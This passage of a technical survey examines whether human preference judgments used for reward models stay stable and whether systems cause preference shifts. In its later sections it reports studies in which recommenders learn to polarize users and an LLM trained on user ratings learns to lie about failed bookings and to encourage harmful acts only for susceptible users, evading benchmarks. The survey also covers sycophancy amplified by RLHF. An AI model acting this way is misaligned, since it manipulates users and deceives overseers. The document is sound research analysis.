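With two states and three actions, there are six equations in four unknowns. The extra equations make it possible to test the fixed-reward assumption, because if the reward differs between the two environments, the equations will usually contradict each other. But a contradiction can also come from a wrong discount factor, a wrong noise level or a person who misunderstands the new environment. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the choice probabilities cause large errors in the inferred reward.

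A model can also fit choice data well when its assumptions are wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studied experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. In a toy problem with two experts, every assumed pair of discount factors gave exactly one reward that reproduced their behaviour. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour.

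The assumption that the reward is fixed can supply the missing information. If a task ends on a known date, a person's last choice reflects only the immediate reward and any known final payoff, and each earlier choice also reflects one more step into the future. Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst who sees these choices can recover a constant reward, provided that the person can reach every state and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. If the reward may differ at each step, it is as ambiguous as before. Being able to recover the reward is a good reason to assume it is fixed, but an analyst who does so can't then present the result as evidence that the reward was constant.

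Another solution is to assume that one action in each state has a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving the story to zero. This separates readers' enjoyment of the current episode from their wish to find out what happens next. If the true reward were not zero, the model would fit just as well. For example, if a new game gave readers something better to do, the model would infer that they had tired of the story.

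An *exclusion restriction* is an assumption that some variable affects one part of the model and not another. Magnac and Thesmar use one to recover the discount factor. Suppose a choice has the same current value in two situations, but its expected future advantage differs by 0.5. If its log-odds differ by 0.45, the discount factor is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. But if the current values actually differ by 0.1 in the other direction, the log-odds differ by only 0.35, and the estimate falls to 0.7. When the two situations are two dates, a small change in taste therefore looks like much greater impatience. A second exclusion restriction would give a second estimate, and a disagreement between the two would reveal the error.

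Analysts don't always need to recover the whole reward. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new policies are the same for every reward that fits the choice data. It is worth checking whether the prediction an analyst needs is one of these before collecting more data.

### Choices among menus

Someone who is learning what she likes and someone whose taste is changing can make the same choices for today, but they may choose differently when deciding now what to have next month.

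Suppose the news reader is unsure whether she likes A. She thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she will find it worth 1 more to her than B, and a 3/4 chance that she will find it worth 1 less. A's expected advantage is −0.5, so she picks B today, and she picks B again if she has to commit to one source for next month. Expecting to learn more about her taste doesn't change that commitment, because her current estimate already averages over what she might learn. But she would give up as much as 0.25 to keep both sources available, since there is a 1/4 chance that she will want to switch to A and gain 1. A reader who is certain that her taste will shift towards A also picks B today, but she commits to A for next month and gives up nothing to keep both sources available.

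*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) develops a general theory of such choices. Choices in a single period cannot distinguish people who are learning about a fixed taste from people whose tastes are evolving, but choices among menus after different histories can. Under Weak Dominance, one of Duraj's conditions for learning, a person will always exchange a menu of uncertain options for one that lets her choose directly from all the prizes those options could yield.

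The test can reject learning more easily than confirm it. In Duraj's theory, gradual learning is a special case of evolving taste, so someone who passes every test for learning could still have a taste that drifts unpredictably. Applying the theory also requires long-run choice frequencies from many menus after each history, which few datasets contain.

Duraj assumes that the menu a person faces doesn't affect how her beliefs and tastes develop. A recommender system violates this assumption if what it shows people changes what they like. An analyst would then have to offer the menus outside the system, or choose them at random and keep them brief.

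### Response times

Choices between two options reveal a preference's strength only relative to noise, and response times can separate the two. In a standard psychological model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v that reflects how much better it is, and the threshold a reflects how careful the person is. With noise of standard size,

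log-odds of choosing the better option = 2av

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Suppose two readers both choose A 80% of the time, so that threshold times drift, av, is 0.69 for each. The first has a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.69, and takes 0.87 units of time on average. The second has a threshold of 2 and half the drift, and takes 3.46. The slower reader has a weaker preference but gathers more evidence before choosing. If one person moved from the first pattern to the second, she would still choose A 80% of the time even though her reward gap had halved.

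*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* makes the stronger claim that adapting to unseen people from binary labels alone is "fundamentally impossible". But its proof covers only a simplified single-layer transformer that has to estimate a person's reward from the average of her labelled comparisons using a fixed linear rule. Ordinary logistic regression recovers the same reward parameters from binary labels when the noise level is known and there are enough varied comparisons. Response times are most useful when the noise level is unknown or may have changed.

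Response times don't help separate beliefs from preferences, since a person who is confident that A is good may decide as fast as one who simply likes it. They also include the time people spend reading the options or looking at their phones, so raters should see answers of similar length, and an analyst should check for long pauses.

### Stated beliefs and randomized experiments

Because choice data don't record beliefs, many econometric models assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That rules out most of the belief changes an analyst might want to detect. Analysts can instead ask people directly what they believe. If the news reader says in both months that A has a 60% chance of being good, a change in that belief can't explain her switch. If her answer goes from 15% to 85%, her choices are consistent with a constant reward.

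People may adjust their answers to justify their choices. Someone who has come to enjoy A may start to call it accurate, and the analyst would then mistake a changed reward for a changed belief. Bets are harder to distort. An offer of $10 if an independent check finds A accurate gives her a reason to report her real opinion, and whether she accepts depends on how accurate she thinks A is, not on whether she enjoys reading it.

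An experimenter can also change beliefs by giving a randomly chosen half of the readers a corrected accuracy rating for A. Age, season and drifting tastes affect both groups alike, so a difference in their later choices comes from the correction. To conclude that the correction worked by changing beliefs, the experimenter must assume that it changed nothing else, which is called an exclusion restriction. Randomization doesn't guarantee this, because a message about accuracy might also make people care more about accuracy, as in Dietrich and List's account of how preferences change. Asking the readers how much they care about accuracy, as well as how accurate they think A is, would help to detect this.

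If the app promotes A to a randomly chosen half of its users, the difference in choices between the two groups measures the effect of the promotion. It doesn't show whether the promotion gave users information, formed a habit or changed what they value. An experimenter can also send the correction to a random half of each group. If the correction removes the promotion's effect, and users care about accuracy as much as before, a change in belief is the best explanation.

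| Added data | What they help to separate | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measurements of the state, such as thirst or past exposure | State and reward | The same values recur, and nothing important is missing |
| Choices under new transitions | Immediate reward and the value of what follows | The reward is the same in both environments, and the person understands the new one |
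| Situations that differ only in their future | Impatience and reward | The current value of the choice is equal in both |
| Records that follow individuals | A change in people and a change in who is in the sample | Those who leave would have behaved like similar people who stay |
| Choices by several people with the same evidence | A shift in shared belief and differences in preference | Everyone draws the same belief from the evidence, and mistakes are rare |
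| Choices among menus for a later date | Learning about a fixed taste and a foreseen change of taste | The menus don't affect tastes, and the person foresees her own changes |
| Response times | Noise and strength of preference | Decision time follows the evidence model |
| Stated beliefs or bets | Belief and reward | Answers are honest, or the bets are worth taking seriously |
| Randomized information | Belief and reward | The information changes only beliefs |
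| Randomized exposure | A shift the system caused and one that would have happened anyway | One group's exposure doesn't affect the other |

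## Testing whether human judgments stay the same

Before training a reward model, developers can check whether people's choices shift by asking them the same questions again. A repeated question keeps the options fixed, so a different answer must come from the person, the surroundings or chance. The overall rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these causes. Comparing repeats a few minutes apart in one session with repeats days apart in different sessions gives more information about the cause.

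### Disagreement within and between sessions

Suppose a rater picks A over B with probability p₁ throughout the first session and p₂ throughout the second, and answers independently each time. Two answers from the first session differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and the second session works the same way. One answer from each session differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average disagreement within sessions from the disagreement between them leaves

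between − within = (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rater is noisy but steady, the difference is zero however noisy she is. Any change in the probability makes it positive.

| What happened | Chance of picking A in each session | Disagreement within each session | Disagreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | 80%, 80% | 32%, 32% | 32% |
| Growing noise | 90%, 70% | 18%, 42% | 34% |
| Small drift | 60%, 40% | 48%, 48% | 52% |
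| Reversal | 80%, 20% | 32%, 32% | 68% |

Growing noise and small drift both produce 4 points of excess disagreement between sessions, because the probability that the rater gives a particular answer moved by 20 points in each case. But a rater whose answers get noisier as she tires disagrees with herself more within the second session than within the first, and only drift can reverse her majority answer.

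Because the excess is a square, small drifts are hard to detect. Putting the 4-point excess in the third row two standard errors above zero takes about 1,250 pairs of answers of each kind, while the reversal takes about 14. A third session helps to separate drift from passing moods, because disagreement grows with the time between sessions if a rater's standard is drifting, but not if her mood varies from day to day around a constant average.

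A rater who remembers her answer from ten minutes ago will probably repeat it. This lowers disagreement within the session and makes ordinary noise between sessions look like drift. Researchers therefore place other questions between the repeated ones and shuffle the layout.

The repeated questions should also vary in difficulty. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated two kinds of noise: answers that vary most when the options are nearly equal in value, and weights on different considerations that vary randomly around a fixed average. Finding that most changed answers concern close calls suggests the first kind. Their simulations also give a reason not to let an algorithm pick every question based on earlier answers. When the simulated person's preferences changed completely and the cases had many features,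 such algorithms did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers.

### Kidney allocation over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In one of these six, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one elderly dependent, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours a week. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

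Boerstler and colleagues measured how often each person departed from their usual answer. The average was around 10–18% for controversial pairs and 1% or less for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, in one case 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. The best predictor of an unstable choice was a small gap between the two patients in the priority implied by that person's other answers (a rank correlation of 0.54 for the controversial pairs).

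The 10–18% rate of changed answers is compatible with fixed values. A softmax chooser with a fixed reward would change its answers in this way, and so would someone who is indifferent between two patients and picks either, a possibility that Boerstler and colleagues raise. The changes also don't show that people lacked settled views. On one pair the answers split 53% to 47%, yet the average person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the split came from steady disagreement between people.

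*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight features for each patient and up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. It analyses the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Instability is the share of a person's answers to a question that differ from the answer they gave more often. It averaged 6% to 20% depending on the question, and was higher for questions with more tradeoffs. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 34% after three sessions and 38% after five.

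This study and the second one by Boerstler and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, so answers can be compared both within and between sessions. The 404 participants completed 1,662 sessions in total, which gives nearly 10,000 within-session pairs of answers, enough to detect quite a small drift. But the stability scores in both papers pool all of a person's answers to a question, whether minutes or days apart, so they measure how much answers vary but not how much of that variation is drift.

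### A model for each session

Repeated questions are a small part of each session. To use the rest, an analyst can fit a separate model to each session's answers, have all the models predict the same large set of comparisons, and count how often they agree. Boerstler and colleagues did this for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million of them in the second study. Their main models gave these results:

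| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person who follows one rule without error | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the simulated person scores below 100%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the second and third rows as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person makes no mistakes. A real person with fixed values and ordinary noise would also score below 88%, so the gap reflects both noise and changes in how people decide.

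For a fairer benchmark, the analyst could fit one set of weights to all of a person's sessions and use it to simulate answers with that person's level of noise. If models fitted to the simulated sessions agreed no more often than models fitted to the real ones, noise could explain the disagreement without any drift. Alternatively, the analyst could split each session in half, fit a model to each half, and compare agreement between halves of the same session with agreement between halves of different sessions.

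Comparing the first two rows of the table probably understates how much people resemble themselves. The table shows people agreeing with themselves only about 6 points more than with strangers, but the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models in the second row used one session each. More data make a fitted model more accurate, which favors the comparison between strangers.

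*Moral Change or Noise?* has better evidence of drift, because it relates agreement to elapsed time. The further apart two sessions are, the less their models agree, after correcting for chance agreement. The rank correlation is small (−0.12) but statistically significant, and constant noise would not produce this decline. However, the correlation pools everyone's sessions, so it could partly reflect differences between people if those who took longer breaks were also less consistent. Comparing short and long gaps within the same person would rule that out.

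The paper also divides participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. Participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable kept using many features, and a measure of cumulative change in their feature weights rose steeply (its correlation with session number was 0.74). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure adds up squared changes between sessions and so can only rise. Random errors in fitting the weights would also raise it.

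The paper gives two possible explanations for why people relied on fewer features. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought by answering, in which case the later answers are better. We can't tell from the choices which explanation is correct. Stable answers also did not go with accurate self-knowledge, since the people with the most stable answers tended to name more features as important than their choices reflected.

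### What instability does to predictions

For each participant, *Moral Change or Noise?* trained a small neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both counts than for people who were stable on both. This gap is almost inevitable, because people who answer the same question differently on different occasions are hard to predict, whether or not their values are changing.

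Error that grows with time since training is more informative. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the doubly unstable group, error rose significantly in three of four of these tests. In the regression for networks trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training added about 3 points of error for this group and about 1 point for the most stable group.

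Drift would produce this pattern, but so would raters who get more careless with each session. Running the test backwards would help to tell the two apart. If values drifted, a network trained on the last session should do progressively worse on earlier sessions. If raters only became more careless, it should do better on earlier sessions, because raters answered more carefully then.

All of this evidence comes from lay people judging imaginary patients over two weeks at most. It is weak evidence about doctors, or about how anyone's values change over years.

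### Swapped choices

Developers could try to catch bad labels by showing raters their recorded choices and asking them to explain or confirm those choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when the recorded choice is wrong. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them an answer and asked them to write a justification for choosing it. Four of these times, Wu secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

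Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant was then shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

Participants missed 91% of the swaps, but this is not an error rate for labels, because Wu made the swaps and nobody does this in ordinary data collection. It also doesn't show that the participants lacked real preferences. In 69 of the 182 missed swaps, the participant's justification fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen. Someone can also miss a swap and still make the same choice if asked again. Wu did not repeat the questions, and leaves the stability of repeated answers to future work.

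The experiment shows that a rater's approval of a recorded choice is weak evidence that the record is right. Anyone checking labels should therefore ask raters the original question again, without showing them the earlier answer.

### Why accuracy hardly moves

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. To test whether this measure would expose unreliable labels, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons, trained reward models on the altered set, and tested them on labels left intact.

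The arithmetic suggests it won't. If random errors reverse a fraction c of the labels, an answer that raters prefer with probability p is recorded as the winner in a fraction c + (1 − 2c)p of comparisons. When p is above one half, this fraction stays above one half until c reaches 50%. Below that rate, errors shrink the reward gap but don't change its sign, and accuracy depends only on the sign. The table shows the gap that a perfectly fitted model would assign to an 80% preference and the accuracy loss Wu measured in the smaller of two reward models.

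| Labels reversed | Fitted gap for an 80% preference | Measured drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy falls a little, because smaller gaps between preferred and rejected answers are harder to learn from limited data. The average gap halved for the model with 86 million parameters when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and for the model with 2 billion when 32.6% were wrong.

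The damage matters when developers use the scores to choose between answers. Wu used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the model trained on intact labels. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

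The effect of label errors also depends on where they fall. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People are least stable on close calls, but this result overstates the danger from ordinary instability because Wu reversed *every* label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the wrong answer. An undecided rater instead picks each answer about half the time, which correctly teaches the model that the two are nearly equal.

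Another reason accuracy does not reveal drift is that developers normally test on comparisons set aside at random from the same data, so the test and training comparisons come from the same period. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred blunt answers in spring and 70% preferred gentle ones in autumn. A reward model trained and tested on spring labels would be right 70% of the time, and the test would not show that its accuracy would fall to 30% in autumn. Developers who record the dates of labels can instead train on earlier ones and test on later ones.

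### Different answers from the same reward

A test that repeats questions also has to keep the instructions and the interface the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed how people answered while trying not to change what they valued. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point per move on ordinary road, gains one for each coin, and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

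The same reward gives two sensible ways to compare the paths, by their score so far or by the highest final score they can still reach. Suppose each path takes three moves. One collects two coins but ends six moves from the destination, while the other collects none and ends two moves away. The first has the higher score so far, −1 against −3, but the second can still reach the higher final score, 45 against 43.

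The researchers tried three ways to steer people towards one ranking or the other: showing them the relevant scores, training them to use those scores, and rewording the question. The table gives the percentage of choices that fitted the intended ranking without and with each intervention.

| Intervention | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the scores | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
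| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last row, asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one they preferred, shifted their choices by 10 points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already judging that way.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions did not change the underlying reward, because they taught everyone the same reward beforehand and excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test. They also consider whether the interventions just taught people the rules better. If so, they argue, the same group's choices should have fitted both rankings best, but each group's choices best fitted the ranking it had been steered towards. They concede that some learning of this kind may have occurred.

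These are good reasons to think that people understood the reward, but people can understand the points in a game without caring about them, and the experiment didn't measure what participants valued afterwards. A person trained to pick the higher score so far would make the same choices as a person who had stopped caring about the destination. The exclusions also weaken the comparison. In the training experiment, the researchers replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the control group and the group trained on the score so far, but only 1 of 11 in the group trained on the final score, so the groups were no longer purely random.

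The best evidence for their view comes from a survey question. People trained to prefer the higher running score rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on the final score. People in the first group mostly followed a rule they only half accepted, which suggests that the training changed their answers more than their opinions. Each group had only ten people, so this conclusion is tentative. A direct test would let participants drive the vehicle themselves after the training, without instructions on how to choose. If those trained on the running score still headed for the destination, the training would have changed only how they answered the questions.

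## Testing whether the system caused the shift

Asking users the same questions repeatedly can show that their answers changed, but not whether they would have changed without the system. This matters when developers keep refitting a reward model to users' choices, because the system's earlier outputs may have influenced those choices. If they did, a refitted model with a fixed reward treats the changed choices as a better estimate of what users wanted all along.

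### A feedback loop that looks like learning

Suppose an app shows a user articles on two topics, A and B, and after each round asks her several times which topic she would rather read. The app uses how often she picks A as its estimate of A's appeal, and shows A in proportion to that estimate in the next round. Seeing A makes her more likely to pick it, with each round adding half of A's share of the feed to her log-odds of picking A. She starts with a 50% chance of picking A, as does a similar group of people who never use the app.

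| Round | A's share of the feed | Her log-odds of picking A afterwards | How often she picks A | Unexposed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 0.53 | 63% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 1.20 | 77% | 50% |

Every refit looks accurate. If the developers hold out some choices from the latest round, the model correctly predicts A's share of them. Its pairwise accuracy rises from 50% to 77%, because a user with a strong preference is easier to predict than an indifferent one. Someone who saw only the successive estimates could easily think the model was converging on her true taste.

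The only warning sign in the app's own data is that each model underestimates A's share in the next round by six or seven points. With 50 choices a round, the standard error is about 7 points, so the developers may not notice. Even if they did, they couldn't tell whether the app had caused the shift or the user's taste was changing anyway.

In this example, showing B has no effect. If showing B raised her preference for B as much as showing A raises her preference for A, the two effects would cancel when each topic filled half the feed, but the balance would be unstable. If a sampling error led the app to show A 55% of the time in the first round, her log-odds would rise by 0.05, and the shift would then grow by about a quarter each round. A chance error in the first estimate would therefore determine which topic she ended up preferring.

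### Randomized holdouts

The most direct test is a randomized holdout, in which developers withhold the system from a random group of users and later offer everyone the same choices. A difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the system. If each person makes one choice, about 47 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 77% and 50%. After a single round the difference is only 6 points, and detecting it with the same probability takes about 1,000 people per group. A short trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a system has no influence over months.

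Both groups have to make their test choices outside the feed. Suppose a user has no preference between the topics and clicks on one in ten articles on each. If 77% of the articles she sees are about A, then 77% of her clicks will be too, even though her taste hasn't changed.

Preferences can appear to shift just because some users leave. Suppose half the users always pick A and half always pick B. If the feed drives away 70% of the users who pick B, A's share among the remaining users rises from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 77%. Analysts therefore have to follow up everyone they assigned to a group, including people who stopped using the app.

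Contact between the groups makes the system's influence look smaller than it is. If exposed users talk to friends in the holdout and raise the holdout's figure from 50% to 60%, the measured effect falls from 27 points to 17. Developers can limit this contact by assigning each town or circle of friends to a single group, but they then need many more people for the same precision.

They also have to decide what the holdout group gets instead. A feed of random articles is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of personalizing the feed, but a poor one for measuring the effect of having a feed at all, because it also moves people. In this example, half of the random articles are about A, which adds 0.25 to the log-odds each round and takes people to 73% after four rounds. Compared with that group, the app seems to have moved its users by only 4 points.

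### Varied exposure, earlier measurements and follow-up

Developers who can't withhold a system can still vary how much of it people get. In the example, they could fix A's share of the feed at 20%, 50% or 80% for randomly chosen users, regardless of what those users picked. After four rounds, the three groups would pick A 60%, 73% and 83% of the time. The log-odds of these rates rise linearly with exposure, and extending the line to zero exposure gives 50%, the same rate as in the unexposed group. Ordinary logs can't replace this experiment, because the people who saw the most of A are largely the people who already liked it. The extrapolation fails if the log-odds don't change linearly with exposure, for example if a moderate amount has more effect than a large one.

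Measuring people before exposure as well as after makes the comparison between groups more precise and shows whether the groups differed from the start. Without a control group, though, developers can't separate the system's effect from the effects of everything else that happened between the two measurements. Answering the first questionnaire may also change how people answer the second. Developers can check for this by having a random subset skip the first.

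A before-and-after comparison can also miss influence when the system *prevents* a change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models an assistant that gradually learns a user's values and also pulls her towards the values it has learned. Suppose her circumstances change and, without the assistant, she would close a tenth of the remaining gap between her old values and better-suited ones at each step. After ten steps she would have covered 65% of the distance. If an assistant pulls her 30% of the way back towards its estimate of her values at each step, and moves that estimate only 5% of the way towards her current values, she covers 29% in the same ten steps. The numbers are invented and the equations are simplified, but in real trials too, someone whose values barely moved may still have been influenced, and only a comparison with people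 who had no assistant would reveal it.

A follow-up after the system stops showing A can measure how long the shift lasts. If it fades within a day, it probably came from a mood or something fresh in the person's memory. If it lasts, it could be a change in belief, habit or value, so duration alone doesn't show that the reward changed. Exposure may also continue after the system stops, because someone who has come to like A can look for it elsewhere.

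A randomized holdout also doesn't show whether the system changed people's preferences, beliefs or emotions. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues includes all three in θ, the parameter that a system can influence, so the trial shows only that some part of θ changed.

### Recommenders with simulated users

Researchers know simulated users' true preferences because they wrote them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used such users to compare a myopic recommender, which tries to engage the user now, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users' choices were more predictable around two other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving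 their tastes there. Users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy.

The researchers used three sets of preferences to score the items users chose: the preferences users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
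| At the time of each choice | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement, but its items had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same way, though less strongly, so making a system myopic doesn't make it harmless.

Real developers can't observe users' preferences, so the 2022 paper also tests whether developers could predict a shift before releasing a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 histories of what simulated users saw and chose, assuming a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the long-horizon one. Measured against users' initial preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, while its actual score was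 −0.08. Developers could use such predictions to decide which systems to test first, but they would still need to run trials.

The researchers deliberately built a setting in which shifting preferences would increase the system's reward, and they acknowledge that real settings may not work this way. The simulation shows that a long-horizon system can find such an opportunity, but it doesn't measure how often one exists.

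*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) proposes a test of the recommender instead of the user. The test compares the actual recommender with the one that the same training process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the actual recommender exploits *user tampering*.

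Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. It made 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. The "strong left" user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into polarization on social media.

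The recommender first tried out articles to learn a user's politics, then mostly showed the opposing side's articles, and spent the second half of the session on the user's own side. For the strong left user, eight right-wing recommendations reduced expected clicks by about 2.4. If they raised her click rate on left-wing articles to the limit, the last fifteen recommendations would gain 5.25 expected clicks. The recommender showed the centrist, whose preferences it couldn't shift, articles that user liked. With partisan users who had not appeared in training, it again polarized first.

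A simple alternative recommended at random for ten rounds, then stuck with the most successful source, and it earned similar rewards. Training still repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy, so developers can't assume a system will avoid influencing users just because influencing them adds little reward.

This definition of tampering helps detect a strategy of influencing users, but it can miss influence that occurs without such a strategy. The two-topic app shows A in proportion to its estimated appeal, and it would follow the same rule if articles didn't change anyone. So it doesn't exploit user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, even though it moved its user by 27 points. Developers need to test both the system's strategy and its effect on people.

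### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had already had safety training and at the start behaved acceptably in almost all cases. They repeatedly let it talk to simulated users and then trained it on the ratings.

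Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings to answers that admitted it. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, because the model could recognize those users from their character descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

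Such a narrow effect is hard to find by comparing averages. If a system shifts the choices of 2% of its users by 50 percentage points and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by 1 percentage point. When the starting rate is near 50%, a trial needs about 39,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Analysts who can identify the susceptible users in advance should report their results separately. Standard tests of the model can also miss the effect. Williams and colleagues found that when 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

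Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

In most of these conversations the simulated users kept the same standard throughout, and the model learned to exploit it. The exception was advice about risky actions, where users who took a harmful step and enjoyed it gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to push them towards it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They ran no experiments with real users, and a language model produced all the ratings, so the 2% result shows what a model can learn to find in a population, but not how many real people are susceptible.

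### How human feedback amplifies sycophancy

For the feedback loop to operate in a language model, people's choices have to change what the model tells them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Let k be how strongly training pursues the reward, which is the inverse of the penalty β on straying from the starting model. They prove that, for any prompt,

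change in probability of agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(k × r)) / Z

The covariance is over answers from the starting model. Agreement is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for a correction, r is the reward model's score, and Z is the average of exp(k × r). If exp(k × r) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections, training makes agreement more common.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 point more than every correction. At k = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, raising its probability to 54%. If the starting model assigns high probability to the correct facts, and so agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises that probability to just 2.7%.

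The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Under Bradley-Terry, the average gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, so it can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The average log-odds are then −0.09, and weak training reduces agreement.

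Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others.

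This is good evidence that biased feedback can change a model, but not that anyone's preferences changed. Raters with a constant liking for agreement would produce the same result, and a fixed reward would describe them well. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. Ordinary users rate answers to their own prompts. If talking to a sycophantic model also made them like agreement more, training on their later ratings would amplify the sycophancy further, which is why experiments on users matter.

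### Experiments on opinions and moral judgments

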